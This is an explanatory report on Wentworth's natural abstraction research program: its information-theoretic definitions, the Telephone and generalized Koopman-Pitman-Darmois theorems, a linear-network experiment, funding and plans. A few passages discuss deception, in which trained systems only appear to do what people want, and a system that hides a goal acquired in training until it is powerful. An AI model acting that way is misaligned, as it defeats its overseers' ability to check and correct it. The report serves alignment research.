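# The natural abstractions research program: its goals and its results, 2020 to 2026

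## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has certain short summaries that are useful for prediction, that everyday human concepts such as "tree" or "water bottle" are among them, and that a wide variety of minds, biological or artificial, will come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has worked since about 2020 to state the conjecture mathematically and then test it. He uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of a complicated system that keeps what matters for predicting other things and drops the rest.

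### A gas in a box

Wentworth's standard example is a gas, modeled as many tiny billiard balls that bounce around in a closed box without friction or loss of energy when they collide. An observer measures the position and velocity of every ball very precisely, but not perfectly, and tries to predict where the balls will be later.

The attempt fails quickly, and a row of balls on a table shows why. A player shoots the first ball at the second with a small angular error, Δθ. If the balls stand a distance L apart, the first ball arrives off centre by about L·Δθ. The second ball then leaves at an angle that is wrong by about (L/2R)·Δθ, where R is the radius of a ball. The error grows by the same factor at every collision, so after n collisions it is about (L/2R)ⁿ·Δθ. With balls ten diameters apart, an error of a billionth of a degree becomes a full degree in nine collisions. Physicists call a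 system chaotic when small errors grow exponentially in this way. Heninger (2023) worked through a similar case, the game of pinball, to show that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so after twelve bounces it has grown from the size of an atom to the size of the disks.

Collisions pass energy from ball to ball, however, without changing the total, so an observer who knows the total to within 1% today will still know it to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed too. Physicists describe an ideal gas with these three numbers (pressure, temperature and volume carry the same information), and they are all that an observer can predict about the distant future from the original measurements.

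The information still exists, because the laws of motion are reversible, but it survives in a form that nobody can use. A ball's position is a real number with endless digits, and as the balls collide, their directions come to depend on later and later digits. The observer knows only the leading ones. Wentworth compares this to hearing only that two secretly flipped coins landed the same way, which tells the listener something about the pair but nothing about either coin alone.

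In a later post, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth generalised the point beyond physics. If a function with a million binary inputs and one binary output is chosen at random from all such functions, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs has less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. This is because the missing inputs leave 2⁵⁰ possible cases, and almost exactly half of them give a 1. Nearly all functions are this sensitive to their inputs. Total energy is a rare exception, and Wentworth tentatively suggests that shared concepts come from such exceptions. He has no general method for finding them.

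A much more capable mind would also have instruments of limited precision, so it would track the same few numbers for the gas as a human physicist does and assign probabilities to everything else. Only a mind with nearly exact knowledge of the starting conditions, and enough computing power to simulate every collision, could do better. *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth's account of his research strategy for that year, quotes a passage that puts this dividing line between superintelligence and omniscience.

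The gas is a favourable case, however. Chaos explains why most details stop mattering, but it doesn't determine how long the remaining summary is. A mole of gas has more than 10²³ variables, and a summary only ten million variables shorter would be useless. Wentworth accepts that only measurement can settle how short the summaries of real systems are. An early reader also objected that the idea suits a concept like the weight of a printed page, but not "humorous" or "accurate". A document about an ancient event may be accurate even if no surviving evidence could ever show it. Wentworth conceded that physical chaos does not yield all human concepts, but maintained that the broader idea of a summary of whatever is relevant elsewhere does, provided that the model includes people's beliefs about the world as well as the world itself.

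### Terms from probability and information theory

The program uses a few standard terms to state the idea exactly, and a bag with two coins can illustrate them. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody draws a coin without looking and flips it twice.

A *random variable* is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. The first flip is a random variable, with heads and tails equally likely for an observer who does not know which coin came out of the bag. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty of a random variable in bits, by the formula H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). For this observer, the first flip has an entropy of 1 bit. For an observer who knows that the coin favours heads, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because heads is a fairly safe guess.

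*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). If the first flip lands heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the second flip rises from 50% to 82%. The mutual information between the two flips is 0.32 bits. Wentworth regards mutual information as a model of what a good definition should achieve, and *The Plan* illustrates this with an example from engineering. Designers of a secure device ensure that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary can still extract secrets with more elaborate statistics, because correlation captures only one kind of dependence. If the mutual information were zero, no adversary could learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

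The identity of the coin is a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe, in this case that the two flips tend to agree. The flips are also *conditionally independent* given the coin, meaning that once you know which coin it is, the first flip doesn't help you predict the second. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)·P(y | z), where x and y are the flips and z is the coin. If the coin favours heads, the second flip has a 90% chance of heads whatever the first flip was, and the 0.32 bits of shared information fall to zero. The natural latent, the central concept in the program's later work, is a latent variable that satisfies this condition and one more.

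A *Bayes net* is a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which others. For the bag, it has an arrow from the coin to each of the two flips. There is no arrow between the flips because they are independent given the coin. The diagram stands for the product P(coin)·P(flip 1 | coin)·P(flip 2 | coin).

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a model Q is from the true probabilities P, and is defined as D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). If the model treats the coin that favours heads as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits per flip. The divergence is zero only when P and Q agree, so it can measure how closely a Bayes net fits. For a net that treats the two flips as independent, it is 0.32 bits, which equals their mutual information. Real systems satisfy a Bayes net's conditions only approximately, and the program's later theorems use this divergence to measure the error.

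Let X be some part of the world, Y another part far away, and f(X) a summary of X. In Wentworth's account, f(X) is a good abstraction if it is much shorter than X and if X and Y are conditionally independent given f(X). He calls this *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the title of his slides for the Topos Institute. In an electric circuit, X might be a resistor and Y a capacitor. Random motion in the wires and air between them removes nearly all information about the resistor's individual molecules, so an engineer can describe the resistor by V = IR, the relation between voltage and current. "Far away" can mean distant in space, distant in time, as with the gas, or separated by any long chain of noisy steps.

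### The three sub-claims

In April 2021 Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

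He called the first two empirical. He considered the third more mathematical, a matter for theorems about which minds learn which abstractions in which environments, though he expected to need experiments to work out what the theorems should be. For the tests, he wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the abstractions in any environment and report them in a standard form.

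The support for abstractability comes mostly from the success of ordinary science. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. Solid objects can also be described with few variables. In the May 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth observed that a water bottle has about a mole of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid.

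Wentworth argued that minds share a preference for certain concepts by pointing to how children learn words. A baby who sees an apple once or twice and hears the word can soon pick out other apples. But for an image of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting images into apples and everything else, and a learner with no preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. So the baby must already favour some ways of dividing up the world. This is a sound argument that babies have such a preference, but they all have much the same kind of brain, so the preference could come from the brain instead of the world. Only a comparison with quite different minds could separate the two explanations. Wentworth told AXRP that his theorems did not yet address which agents would converge.

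Readers of the April 2021 statement objected mainly to the second and third claims. One pointed out that languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world differently even though human brains are nearly alike, and that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. A more advanced mind might likewise have natural concepts that people have not yet found. This reader proposed separating the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from the "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is essentially one good set. The sled example supports only the useful abstraction hypothesis. Another reader thought the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, since human ideas of justice probably depend on inherited social instincts, which in turn depend on accidents of evolution. Both objections matter for alignment because the most important concepts there may be more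 like justice than like trees.

### Why it would matter for AI alignment

People care about trees, cars and other people, not the quantum fields that make them up, and they could not state a goal in terms of those fields. Anyone who wants an AI system to respect human wishes must therefore state the goal in higher-level concepts, and the system must have matching concepts. If the hypothesis is true, people and AI systems form matching concepts largely because of how the world is structured. Researchers could then expect to find something close to the human concept of a tree inside a capable system. They could also search for human values among preferences about such objects, a far smaller space than all possible preferences about particles.

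They would still need to recognise the concept when they found it. Interpretability researchers, who study what a neural network's internal states represent, often begin by choosing a unit of analysis, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's activity. These units are often "polysemantic", meaning that each represents several unrelated things. In *The Plan*, Wentworth attributes this to researchers choosing the units themselves. In his view, the network and its training environment determine the natural units, so researchers have to discover them, and a theory of abstraction should tell them how. He therefore considers abstraction a bottleneck for many different approaches to alignment.

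He most hopes to use such a theory for "retargeting the search", which he described in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would first find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. They would then locate the internal process by which the AI searches for ways to achieve a goal, and rewire that process so that the chosen concept becomes its goal. The method assumes that the AI has natural abstractions to point to and a general search process that accepts different goals.

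If both assumptions hold, retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a different goal from the one its developers chose. Developers would still have to decide which goal to choose, and Wentworth doubted that the basic version was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Commenters disputed the second assumption. One argued that the best systems for a task rely on shortcuts specific to it. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, has a great deal of built-in knowledge about how to win, but nearly all of it is useless to a player who wants to own as many pawns as possible. Another doubted that anyone could easily retarget the search of an adult human, even if they could read and edit the brain. Wentworth expected that this would basically work, since people take on new and quite arbitrary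 tasks all the time, though he thought the result would be quite different from a normal human. A critic of the first assumption argued, in *the pointer resolution problem*, that an AI might well have concepts that correspond to what people care about, but that these might still be too fuzzy to serve as a target. In that case, a weak form of the hypothesis would be true but would be of little help with retargeting.

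### People and funding

The program is very small. Wentworth began it alone, and David Lorell later joined him. Wentworth's first grant for testing the hypothesis was $35,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not vote. Evan Hubinger, the manager who wrote up the grant, thought the work very exciting and expected it to help explain how AI models work internally. He also wrote that Wentworth's earlier writing alone would have been enough for him to support the grant, because he thought researchers with a good record should have something like tenure.

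The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype: $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, was to receive the money on behalf of both. The two recommended grants total $488,000, about fourteen times the 2021 grant and a little over 1% of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round.

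## 2020 to 2021: The plan to build a tool that measures abstractions

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that AI researchers would produce a system that pursues human values if they carried on as they were, with larger neural networks and more data but no new theory of alignment. The next year, he announced a project to test the hypothesis.

Wentworth's argument starts with a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees but has no variable for "tree", so anyone who wanted to give a machine a goal about trees would still have to specify which patterns of molecules count as one. Similarly, a molecular simulation of people would contain human values but have no variable for them. Researchers had found, however, that some neural networks trained only to predict data have a single neuron, or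 a simple combination of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and that a network with limited capacity has to rely on such summaries because it can't pass every detail along. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple internal representation of human values.

Developers would then train the system further on data about what people want. This data is always a proxy, because ratings record what raters approved of, and raters make mistakes. A system that already had a good model of human values might use that model as a shortcut for predicting the ratings, and so end up aimed at the values themselves. For this to work, the data has to be good enough that human values help predict the ratings, but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how raters produce them.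 Wentworth acknowledged that this middle range might not exist. He put the chance of success at this stage at 10 to 20%, which gives 7 to 14% when multiplied by the 70%. He roughly halved the total for the long run, because the first aligned system would have to align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned itself.

Wentworth expected the main failure to be deception, in the sense that developers who keep whatever seems to work will select systems that appear to do what people want, whether or not they do. One reader worried more about a system that acquires a goal of its own in training and hides it until it is powerful enough to act. Wentworth later distinguished between the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and human values themselves, which the 2020 figures did not clearly separate. He raised his confidence that the things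 people care about are natural abstractions to at least 85%, but was much less sure about human values, which vary more between cultures.

Even in the favourable case, researchers would have to find the representation inside the network. Wentworth did not expect it to be a single neuron, and he did not know what kind of mathematical object to look for. He called this the main limit on the approach and thought that both interpretability and general theory could help with it.

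### Three experiments and a thermometer

Wentworth wanted a theory that would apply to any system, partly because he had met the same problem outside AI. He told AXRP that he had started with bacteria and financial markets. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking its concentration while swimming. The cell keeps going while the concentration rises, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction when the concentration falls. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and keeping an internal model of its surroundings, but their equations describe large systems of chemical reactions, and they have no method for extracting the internal model from those equations. Someone looking at the numbers inside a neural network has much the same problem.

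The project he announced in April 2021 included a type of experiment for each of the hypothesis's three parts. To test abstractability, he would run a fairly detailed simulation of something realistic and measure whether the information that one part carries about distant parts fits into a short summary. To test human-compatibility, he would use the same kind of simulation and check whether the summaries match things that people recognise. In a simulated gearbox, for example, the summary of all the atoms in a gear should be the gear's angle of rotation. To test convergence, he would train AI models in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, and look for those abstractions inside the models.

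This work required two algorithms that did not yet exist. One would compute the summaries in a simulation of reasonable size, and the other would efficiently check whether a trained model had learned a particular summary. With both, Wentworth planned to alternate between experiment and theory. He would train various systems in various environments, see which abstractions they learned, and build a mathematical model that fitted the results. He would then prove what he could and aim the next experiments at cases the theorems did not cover.

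The project's ultimate goal was the abstraction thermometer, which Wentworth described as a system that provably learns all the learnable abstractions in a fairly general class of environments. The final test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to apply this system to the real world and check whether it learned concepts that people recognise. Wentworth committed at least six months to the project.

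One reader thought the goal might be too ambitious to be safe or practical, because much of science consists of finding the right abstractions, and a practical algorithm that found all of them would be close to a superintelligent AI. The same reader doubted that the tool could produce a definite list of abstractions. In real data, one more variable nearly always improves predictions a little. Even for a gas in a box, an observer who also checks for air currents can make slightly better predictions than the gas law gives. It would then be more useful to ask how much information each extra variable adds, and there may be no natural place to stop adding them. A later reviewer complained that the announcement did not explain what would count as success or failure. This is a weakness of the final test, which depends on people recognising concepts in the output, because Wentworth did not say how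 many concepts they should recognise or how closely those should match.

### A linear world of 50,000 variables

Calculating exactly how one part of a large Bayes net depends on another requires accounting for every possible state of the variables in between. This problem is #P-hard, which is thought to be even harder than NP-hard. Wentworth therefore began with a system in which the calculation is easy. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, he built an artificial system where every variable is a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. He suggested picturing a solid object whose small pieces push on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

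The network had 50,000 variables, laid out on a plane and joined to their neighbours in a mesh of triangles, with random weights on the connections. Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between each variable in one and each variable in the other. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and in a linear Gaussian system it captures all the dependence between them.

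The result is a table of 109 by 129 numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into separate patterns. Each pattern links one weighted combination of variables in the first neighbourhood to one in the second, and has a singular value that measures its strength. If only three singular values are nonzero, three numbers about the first neighbourhood contain everything in it that is relevant to the second.

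The largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth counted at most seven values that might differ from zero. He thought that only three probably did, because the rest were small enough to be rounding errors, so three numbers could probably replace more than a hundred.

He then repeated the calculation with the first neighbourhood and a third one elsewhere in the network. About three numbers again seemed to be enough, and the two most important combinations of variables were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. An observer in either distant place would therefore need nearly the same summary of the first neighbourhood. This is a small example of what the hypothesis predicts, since a natural summary should not change from one observer to another.

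Any influence that leaves a neighbourhood has to pass through the variables on its boundary, so the boundary is always a complete summary of what lies inside, for every observer. This alone might have explained the result, so Wentworth tested that explanation by enlarging a neighbourhood step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat.

Wentworth presented the result in May 2021 at an online summit for AI safety researchers and specialists in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them. The summit took place on six days between 4 and 19 May, according to Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. The steeply falling numbers on Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute match the singular values of this network digit for digit. In his abstract, on the Topos Institute's *Finding the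 Right Abstractions* (2021), he made the much broader claim that alien minds with similar data would probably use most of the abstractions people use every day.

The demonstration supports only a small part of the hypothesis. It shows that a short, stable summary can arise in a large network without being designed in. The network was random and contained nothing a person would recognise, such as a tree or a gear, so the demonstration has no bearing on human-compatibility. Testing convergence would require training AI models on the network, which Wentworth did not do.

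The layout also matters. On a plane, as in physical space, most variables are many steps apart. When Wentworth tried a random graph in which any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to ten or twelve variables, and those for different observers matched only some of the time. He had set the strength of the connections at the boundary between two uninteresting cases: with weaker connections, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominates the whole network. He reasoned that a system that abstracts well at this boundary should do so at any connection strength. A commenter noted that, unlike a random network, the world contains organisms and machines that adjust many of their parts together to hold some quantity steady, and that such coordination would rarely arise by chance.

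Wentworth thought that the method might work directly on physical systems with enough friction to prevent chaos. It could also be a powerful tool for looking inside a neural network if the network was large, deep and close to linear, but he had no network that met these conditions. He returned to the same kind of question in August 2023 in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (Wentworth, 2023), which set up a check on the gravitational pull between two clusters of particles.

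### Why the method failed on chaotic systems

Wentworth next planned to extend the method to nonlinear systems. Engineers often treat a curved relationship as a straight line over a short range, and he hoped to do the same with chaotic systems. Within a small region, he could measure how fast neighbouring paths move apart, a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. He expected to use such measurements to work out which information chaos destroys and which survives. In his six-month report of September 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that this plan had run "straight into a brick wall".

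Local measurements cannot detect chaos, because chaos depends on the whole path of a system. A chaotic system keeps returning close to where it has been, and the long loop that brings it back lies outside any small region. Consider two rules, one that doubles a number at every step and another that doubles it and then drops the digits before the decimal point, so that it stays between 0 and 1. If an observer knows the starting number to within 0.001, the error grows to about 1 after ten steps under either rule. Under the first rule, the number has grown by the same factor, so the observer still knows it as accurately in percentage terms. Under the second, an error of 1 covers the entire range, so the observer knows nothing about the number. Yet over a short range both rules are the same straight line with a slope of 2, so Wentworth could not tell from local measurements which one would erase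 the information.

One reader of the report thought Wentworth had moved too quickly from the easiest case to the hardest. Not every useful system is chaotic, and linear systems with feedback, for example, might have been a manageable next step. But Wentworth thought chaos was central to how abstraction works in practice, so he believed his methods had to handle it. He gave up on quick experiments and went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing".

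Wentworth's basic problem was how to write an abstraction down. For example, the wood in one part of a chair gives information about the wood in another part. If each part consists of 100 small patches with ten possible states each, a full list of one part's possible states has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. People have concepts for chairs but cannot hold such a list in their heads, so there must be a more compact form. Physicists already had one for chaotic systems like gases. They describe a gas by its conserved quantities, which stay the same as the gas changes, and by a particular family of probability distributions built from those quantities. Wentworth tried to extend both ideas beyond physics, and each effort led to a theorem.

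### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named his Telephone Theorem after the game in which people whisper a message down a line, and little of the original is left by the end. In plain terms, the theorem is that when information passes through a very long series of steps, each piece of it either survives intact or disappears completely.

Let M₀ be the original message, M₁ what the first listener hears, M₂ what the second hears, and so on. Each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it, so the series is a *Markov chain*.

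1. No listener can know more about the original than the previous person passed on. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) therefore can't rise as n grows. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information is never negative. A quantity that never rises and never drops below zero has to level off at some value, which may be zero.
3. Once it has levelled off, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain the same amount of information about M₀. Because Mₙ₊₁ gets all its information through Mₙ, they must contain the same information. Hence P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of messages that can occur together.
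4. Define fₙ(Mₙ) as the set of probabilities that a listener who hears Mₙ should assign to the possible originals. By step 3, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. This is a conserved quantity, and everything that the messages still reveal about the original is contained in it.

Wentworth calls an exact equality of this kind a deterministic constraint.

A two-bit message shows both outcomes. Suppose everyone in the line copies the first bit perfectly but gets the second bit wrong with probability 0.1. Each step multiplies the correlation between the second bit and its original value by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so after ten steps the correlation is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The mutual information falls even faster, from 0.53 bits after one step to 0.08 after five and less than 0.01 after ten. The first bit still carries its full 1 bit of information however many steps there are. In the limit, the whole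 message carries exactly 1 bit of information about the original, and the conserved quantity is the value of the first bit.

To apply the theorem to the physical world, Wentworth replaces the listeners with layers of matter. The temperature of a toaster affects a distant thermometer only through the air in between, which can be divided into nested shells. Each shell is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a Bayes net into two sides, so that once you know the variables in the blanket, learning about the inside adds no information about the outside. The shells form a chain like the line of whisperers. Layers can also follow one another in time. For the gas in a box, each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules, and only the conserved quantities, such as total energy, persist in the long run. The theorem extends this reasoning to distance in space and to any other series of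 layers.

Wentworth at first dropped the idea behind this result. He had worked out early on that only an exact equality can conserve information perfectly, but this seemed to apply only to systems without randomness. Two and a half months later, while looking at a drawing of nested Markov blankets, he noticed that mutual information must level off along the sequence of blankets, and recognized this as the condition he had dropped.

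The equality may also hold only in the limit, which Wentworth called "the big loophole". Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, each with a random error of typical size σ, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new piece, so the number of strings doubles every round. No string ever has exactly the length of the one it was copied from, yet some information about the original survives forever. The average length converges because the independent errors of many strings largely cancel. In the tenth round, when there are 1,024 strings, the average moves by only about σ/32. However many rounds follow, it still measures the original length with an error of no more than about σ. If each string were copied only once, the errors would add up without limit and the information would vanish. Wentworth suspected that conserved quantities that appear only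 in the limit are always averages like this one, but he had no proof.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a later note by one of the program's outside reviewers, proves steps 3 and 4 when the variables have finitely many values and mutual information stays exactly constant from one message to the next. The proof doesn't cover the strings, because their lengths vary continuously and their mutual information is never exactly constant.

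The practical appeal was that one could find a conserved quantity by searching for functions that are equal on neighbouring layers, instead of summing over all the possible states of the air. The search can still be difficult, but it is far more manageable, and the functions are a compact way to store the abstraction. Wentworth also believed that the natural abstractions of an environment would fit into one overall set of concepts, and that each mind's concepts would be estimates of part of that set.

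The theorem describes the limit of infinite distance, but real distances are finite. If the error rate in the line of whisperers is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the correlation is still 0.82 after a hundred steps and falls to 0.14 only after a thousand. Whether a listener is "far away" depends on how noisy the steps are, and the theorem doesn't cover the distances in between. A reader noted that pictures lose detail gradually as the viewer walks away, and suggested that measuring how far each piece of information travels would make more sense. The same reader thought that the theorem keeps too much information, because everything a person sees has reached their eyes from a distance, but their picture of the world contains far less information than that.

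Another commenter objected that starlight crosses many light years in what seems like a single step. But light also passes through all the space in between, and it counts as information that survives nearly intact. The theorem still holds in this case, but physical distance alone doesn't make a summary short. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth wrote that this earlier theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half.

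### The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

While the conserved-quantity idea lay abandoned, Wentworth worked on an older theorem about summaries of data. Suppose someone flips a bent coin a thousand times to estimate its chance of landing heads. They need to keep only the number of heads, because the order of the flips adds no information about that chance. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. For measurements drawn from a bell curve with unknown centre and width, two numbers, the sample's average and spread, are enough however many measurements there are.

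Most kinds of data can't be compressed so well. In 1935 and 1936, Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman independently showed that, for repeated independent measurements, a summary of fixed size exists only if the probabilities have a special form known as the *exponential family*:

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here x is a measurement, θ stands for the unknown parameters, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data and the parameters interact only through the product f(θ)·g(x). When there are many measurements, the exponents add, so the sum of g(x) over all of them is a sufficient statistic. For the coin, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum is the number of heads. The family includes the bell curve, the Poisson distribution and many other common distributions.

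The theorem holds only under some technical conditions. One is that the parameter must not change which values are possible. For example, if a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown upper limit, the largest value seen so far is a sufficient statistic, even though this family of distributions does not have the exponential form. The summary must also be reasonably smooth. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that any list of real numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits, so without this condition a one-dimensional summary could hold all the data.

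Classical treatments contain assumptions of this kind. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman assumed that the probability density was differentiable. In *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families* (1974), Hipp proved a version that assumes that a small change in the data can't cause a disproportionately large change in the summary, and that the parameters can't rule out any range of values.

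Wentworth needed a theorem for variables that influence one another, because the parts of a physical system are not independent measurements. His generalized version has three main assumptions:

- For any given value of the parameters Θ, the continuous variables X₁ to Xₙ form a Bayes net.
- The net is sparse, meaning that each variable interacts directly with only a few others.
- A summary of D numbers contains everything that the variables reveal about Θ.

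The conclusion is that the distribution must have the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ)·Σ gᵢ) · ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents, Θ₀) · ∏ P(Xⱼ | parents, Θ)

where the parents of a variable are those with arrows into it. The sum and the first product cover nearly all the variables. Their direct dependence on one another is fixed at some reference value Θ₀, so Θ affects them only through the sum of the features gᵢ, each of which involves one variable and its parents. The last product covers a limited number of exceptions, which may depend on Θ in any way at all. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²·D exceptions. In a network of a million variables with k = 6 and a summary of ten numbers, this means fewer than 360.

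The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability under Θ and its probability under Θ₀. Because the net is sparse, this logarithm is a sum of many terms that each involve only a few variables. By assumption, D numbers determine the whole sum for every value of Θ. With so few numbers, only a few exceptional variables and their surroundings can be represented separately, and everything else has to enter through a sum. When the measurements are independent and identically distributed, there are no exceptions, because any exceptional variable could be swapped with an ordinary one.

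Wentworth hoped to show that distant parts of any large system are related through exponential-family distributions. An abstraction would then need only a list of features and a weight for each, instead of the 10¹⁰⁰ entries the chair had seemed to need. He suspected that the features would be the conserved quantities of the Telephone Theorem. The physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs described a gas this way, using an exponential-family distribution whose features are quantities like energy and the number of particles. But Wentworth was still unsure how the variables in his theorem should correspond to the parts of a physical system.

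Neither theorem proves abstractability, the claim that a short summary exists, which also leaves a gap in the argument. The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes that such a summary exists. The Telephone Theorem shows that conserved quantities carry whatever information survives over a long distance, but it doesn't limit how many there are, so a system with a million conserved quantities would satisfy it. In 2023, in reply to the outside reviewers, Wentworth conceded that his experience with physics had led him to treat "conserved" as if it practically implied "low-dimensional".

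### The position in September 2021

By the time of the six-month report, Wentworth had combined the two theorems into a conjecture about what all abstractions look like. He proposed that a detailed probability distribution over the world can be written as a distribution in which distant parts carry no information about each other, multiplied by an exponential term. The exponent is a sum of features, each depending only on a small local group of variables, with weights set by the high-level state of the system. Apart from a small number of exceptions, all long-range relationships come from this term. He had rough arguments for the conjecture under some extra assumptions, but no general proof.

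He still had to determine which conserved quantities are possible, prove or disprove the conjecture, and find an efficient algorithm to extract the features from a simulation before he could test the idea on a large system. The linear network remained his only working demonstration, and he had not run any of the three planned types of experiment on a realistic simulation. He nonetheless felt "very close" to the project's first big milestone, a program that takes in a detailed simulation and returns its natural abstractions. In December 2021 he published a timetable for the years ahead.

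## December 2021 to 2022: An eight-year timetable and the first missed target

The timetable appeared in the first version of *The Plan*, a set of questions and answers that Wentworth revised at the end of each of the next three years. He wanted to clear up some basic confusions about agency (what it means for a system to have goals and act on them) and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this a better than 50/50 chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) killed everyone. His median estimate, which he called a gut feeling, was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

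Wentworth thought the arrival date of AGI hardly affected what he should work on. If it were only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop doing theory and build the best system he could from what researchers understood by then. Until that point, he expected even partial gains in understanding to be worth more than anything else he could do.

### Theory before engineering

Wentworth objected to the obvious alternative, which is to work as engineers do and repeatedly build something, measure how well aligned it is and improve it. He argued that this works only if the engineers can recognise an improvement. He doubted that better scores on the proxy measures researchers can invent would lead to an aligned AGI, just as increasing the range of gliders would never get anyone to the moon.

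Wentworth thought alignment researchers did not yet know which approximations work, which details they can ignore or how to break the problem into parts. Engineers who launch satellites know these things and can reuse that knowledge for the next launch. In alignment, an approximation that holds for one type of neural network may fail for the next. He wanted a theory that would apply to future networks and also to bacteria.

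One of Wentworth's examples was modularity, the tendency of organisms and trained networks to consist of fairly separate parts. A researcher could train many networks, measure how modular each one is and fit a curve to the results, but the curve would stop being useful once somebody built a network unlike any of those. A researcher who knew why modularity arises could reason about the new network as well. Wentworth expected such an explanation to closely resemble a mathematical proof, because a proof shows which conditions are necessary. A commenter replied that people understand plenty of mechanisms without formal mathematics, and would drop the objection only if "proof-like" covered almost any reasonable argument.

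The plan still included engineering. Wentworth intended the abstraction thermometer to drive his theory, just as failed attempts to build amplifiers had led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He also expected most of the work to be in crossing what he called the theory-practice gap, between a correct theorem and a working application. He thought this gap would be very hard to cross the first few times and much easier after that. Once engineers had a working field-effect transistor, for example, they could design many other solid-state devices with little new theory.

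Wentworth started with abstraction because he kept needing it for other problems. A researcher can't tell whether a neural network contains an agent without knowing how to divide the network into parts, or whether an AI has the human concept of a car without knowing what form that concept would take inside it. Wentworth reasoned that a problem blocking so many others probably blocked more he had not thought of. After abstraction, he planned to work on "selection theorems", results about the kinds of system that evolution or training tends to produce.

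He predicted that within about five years he would have a workable paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and a set of tools, whether or not other researchers adopted it. He based this on the rate of progress at the time and his sense of how close the ideas were. A good algorithm for extracting abstractions was one way to get there, because researchers could then measure whether a model has a concept of a tree instead of arguing about it. He hoped to have such algorithms "demo-ready in the first half of next year". Engineers would then apply them to interpretability while he moved on to other things.

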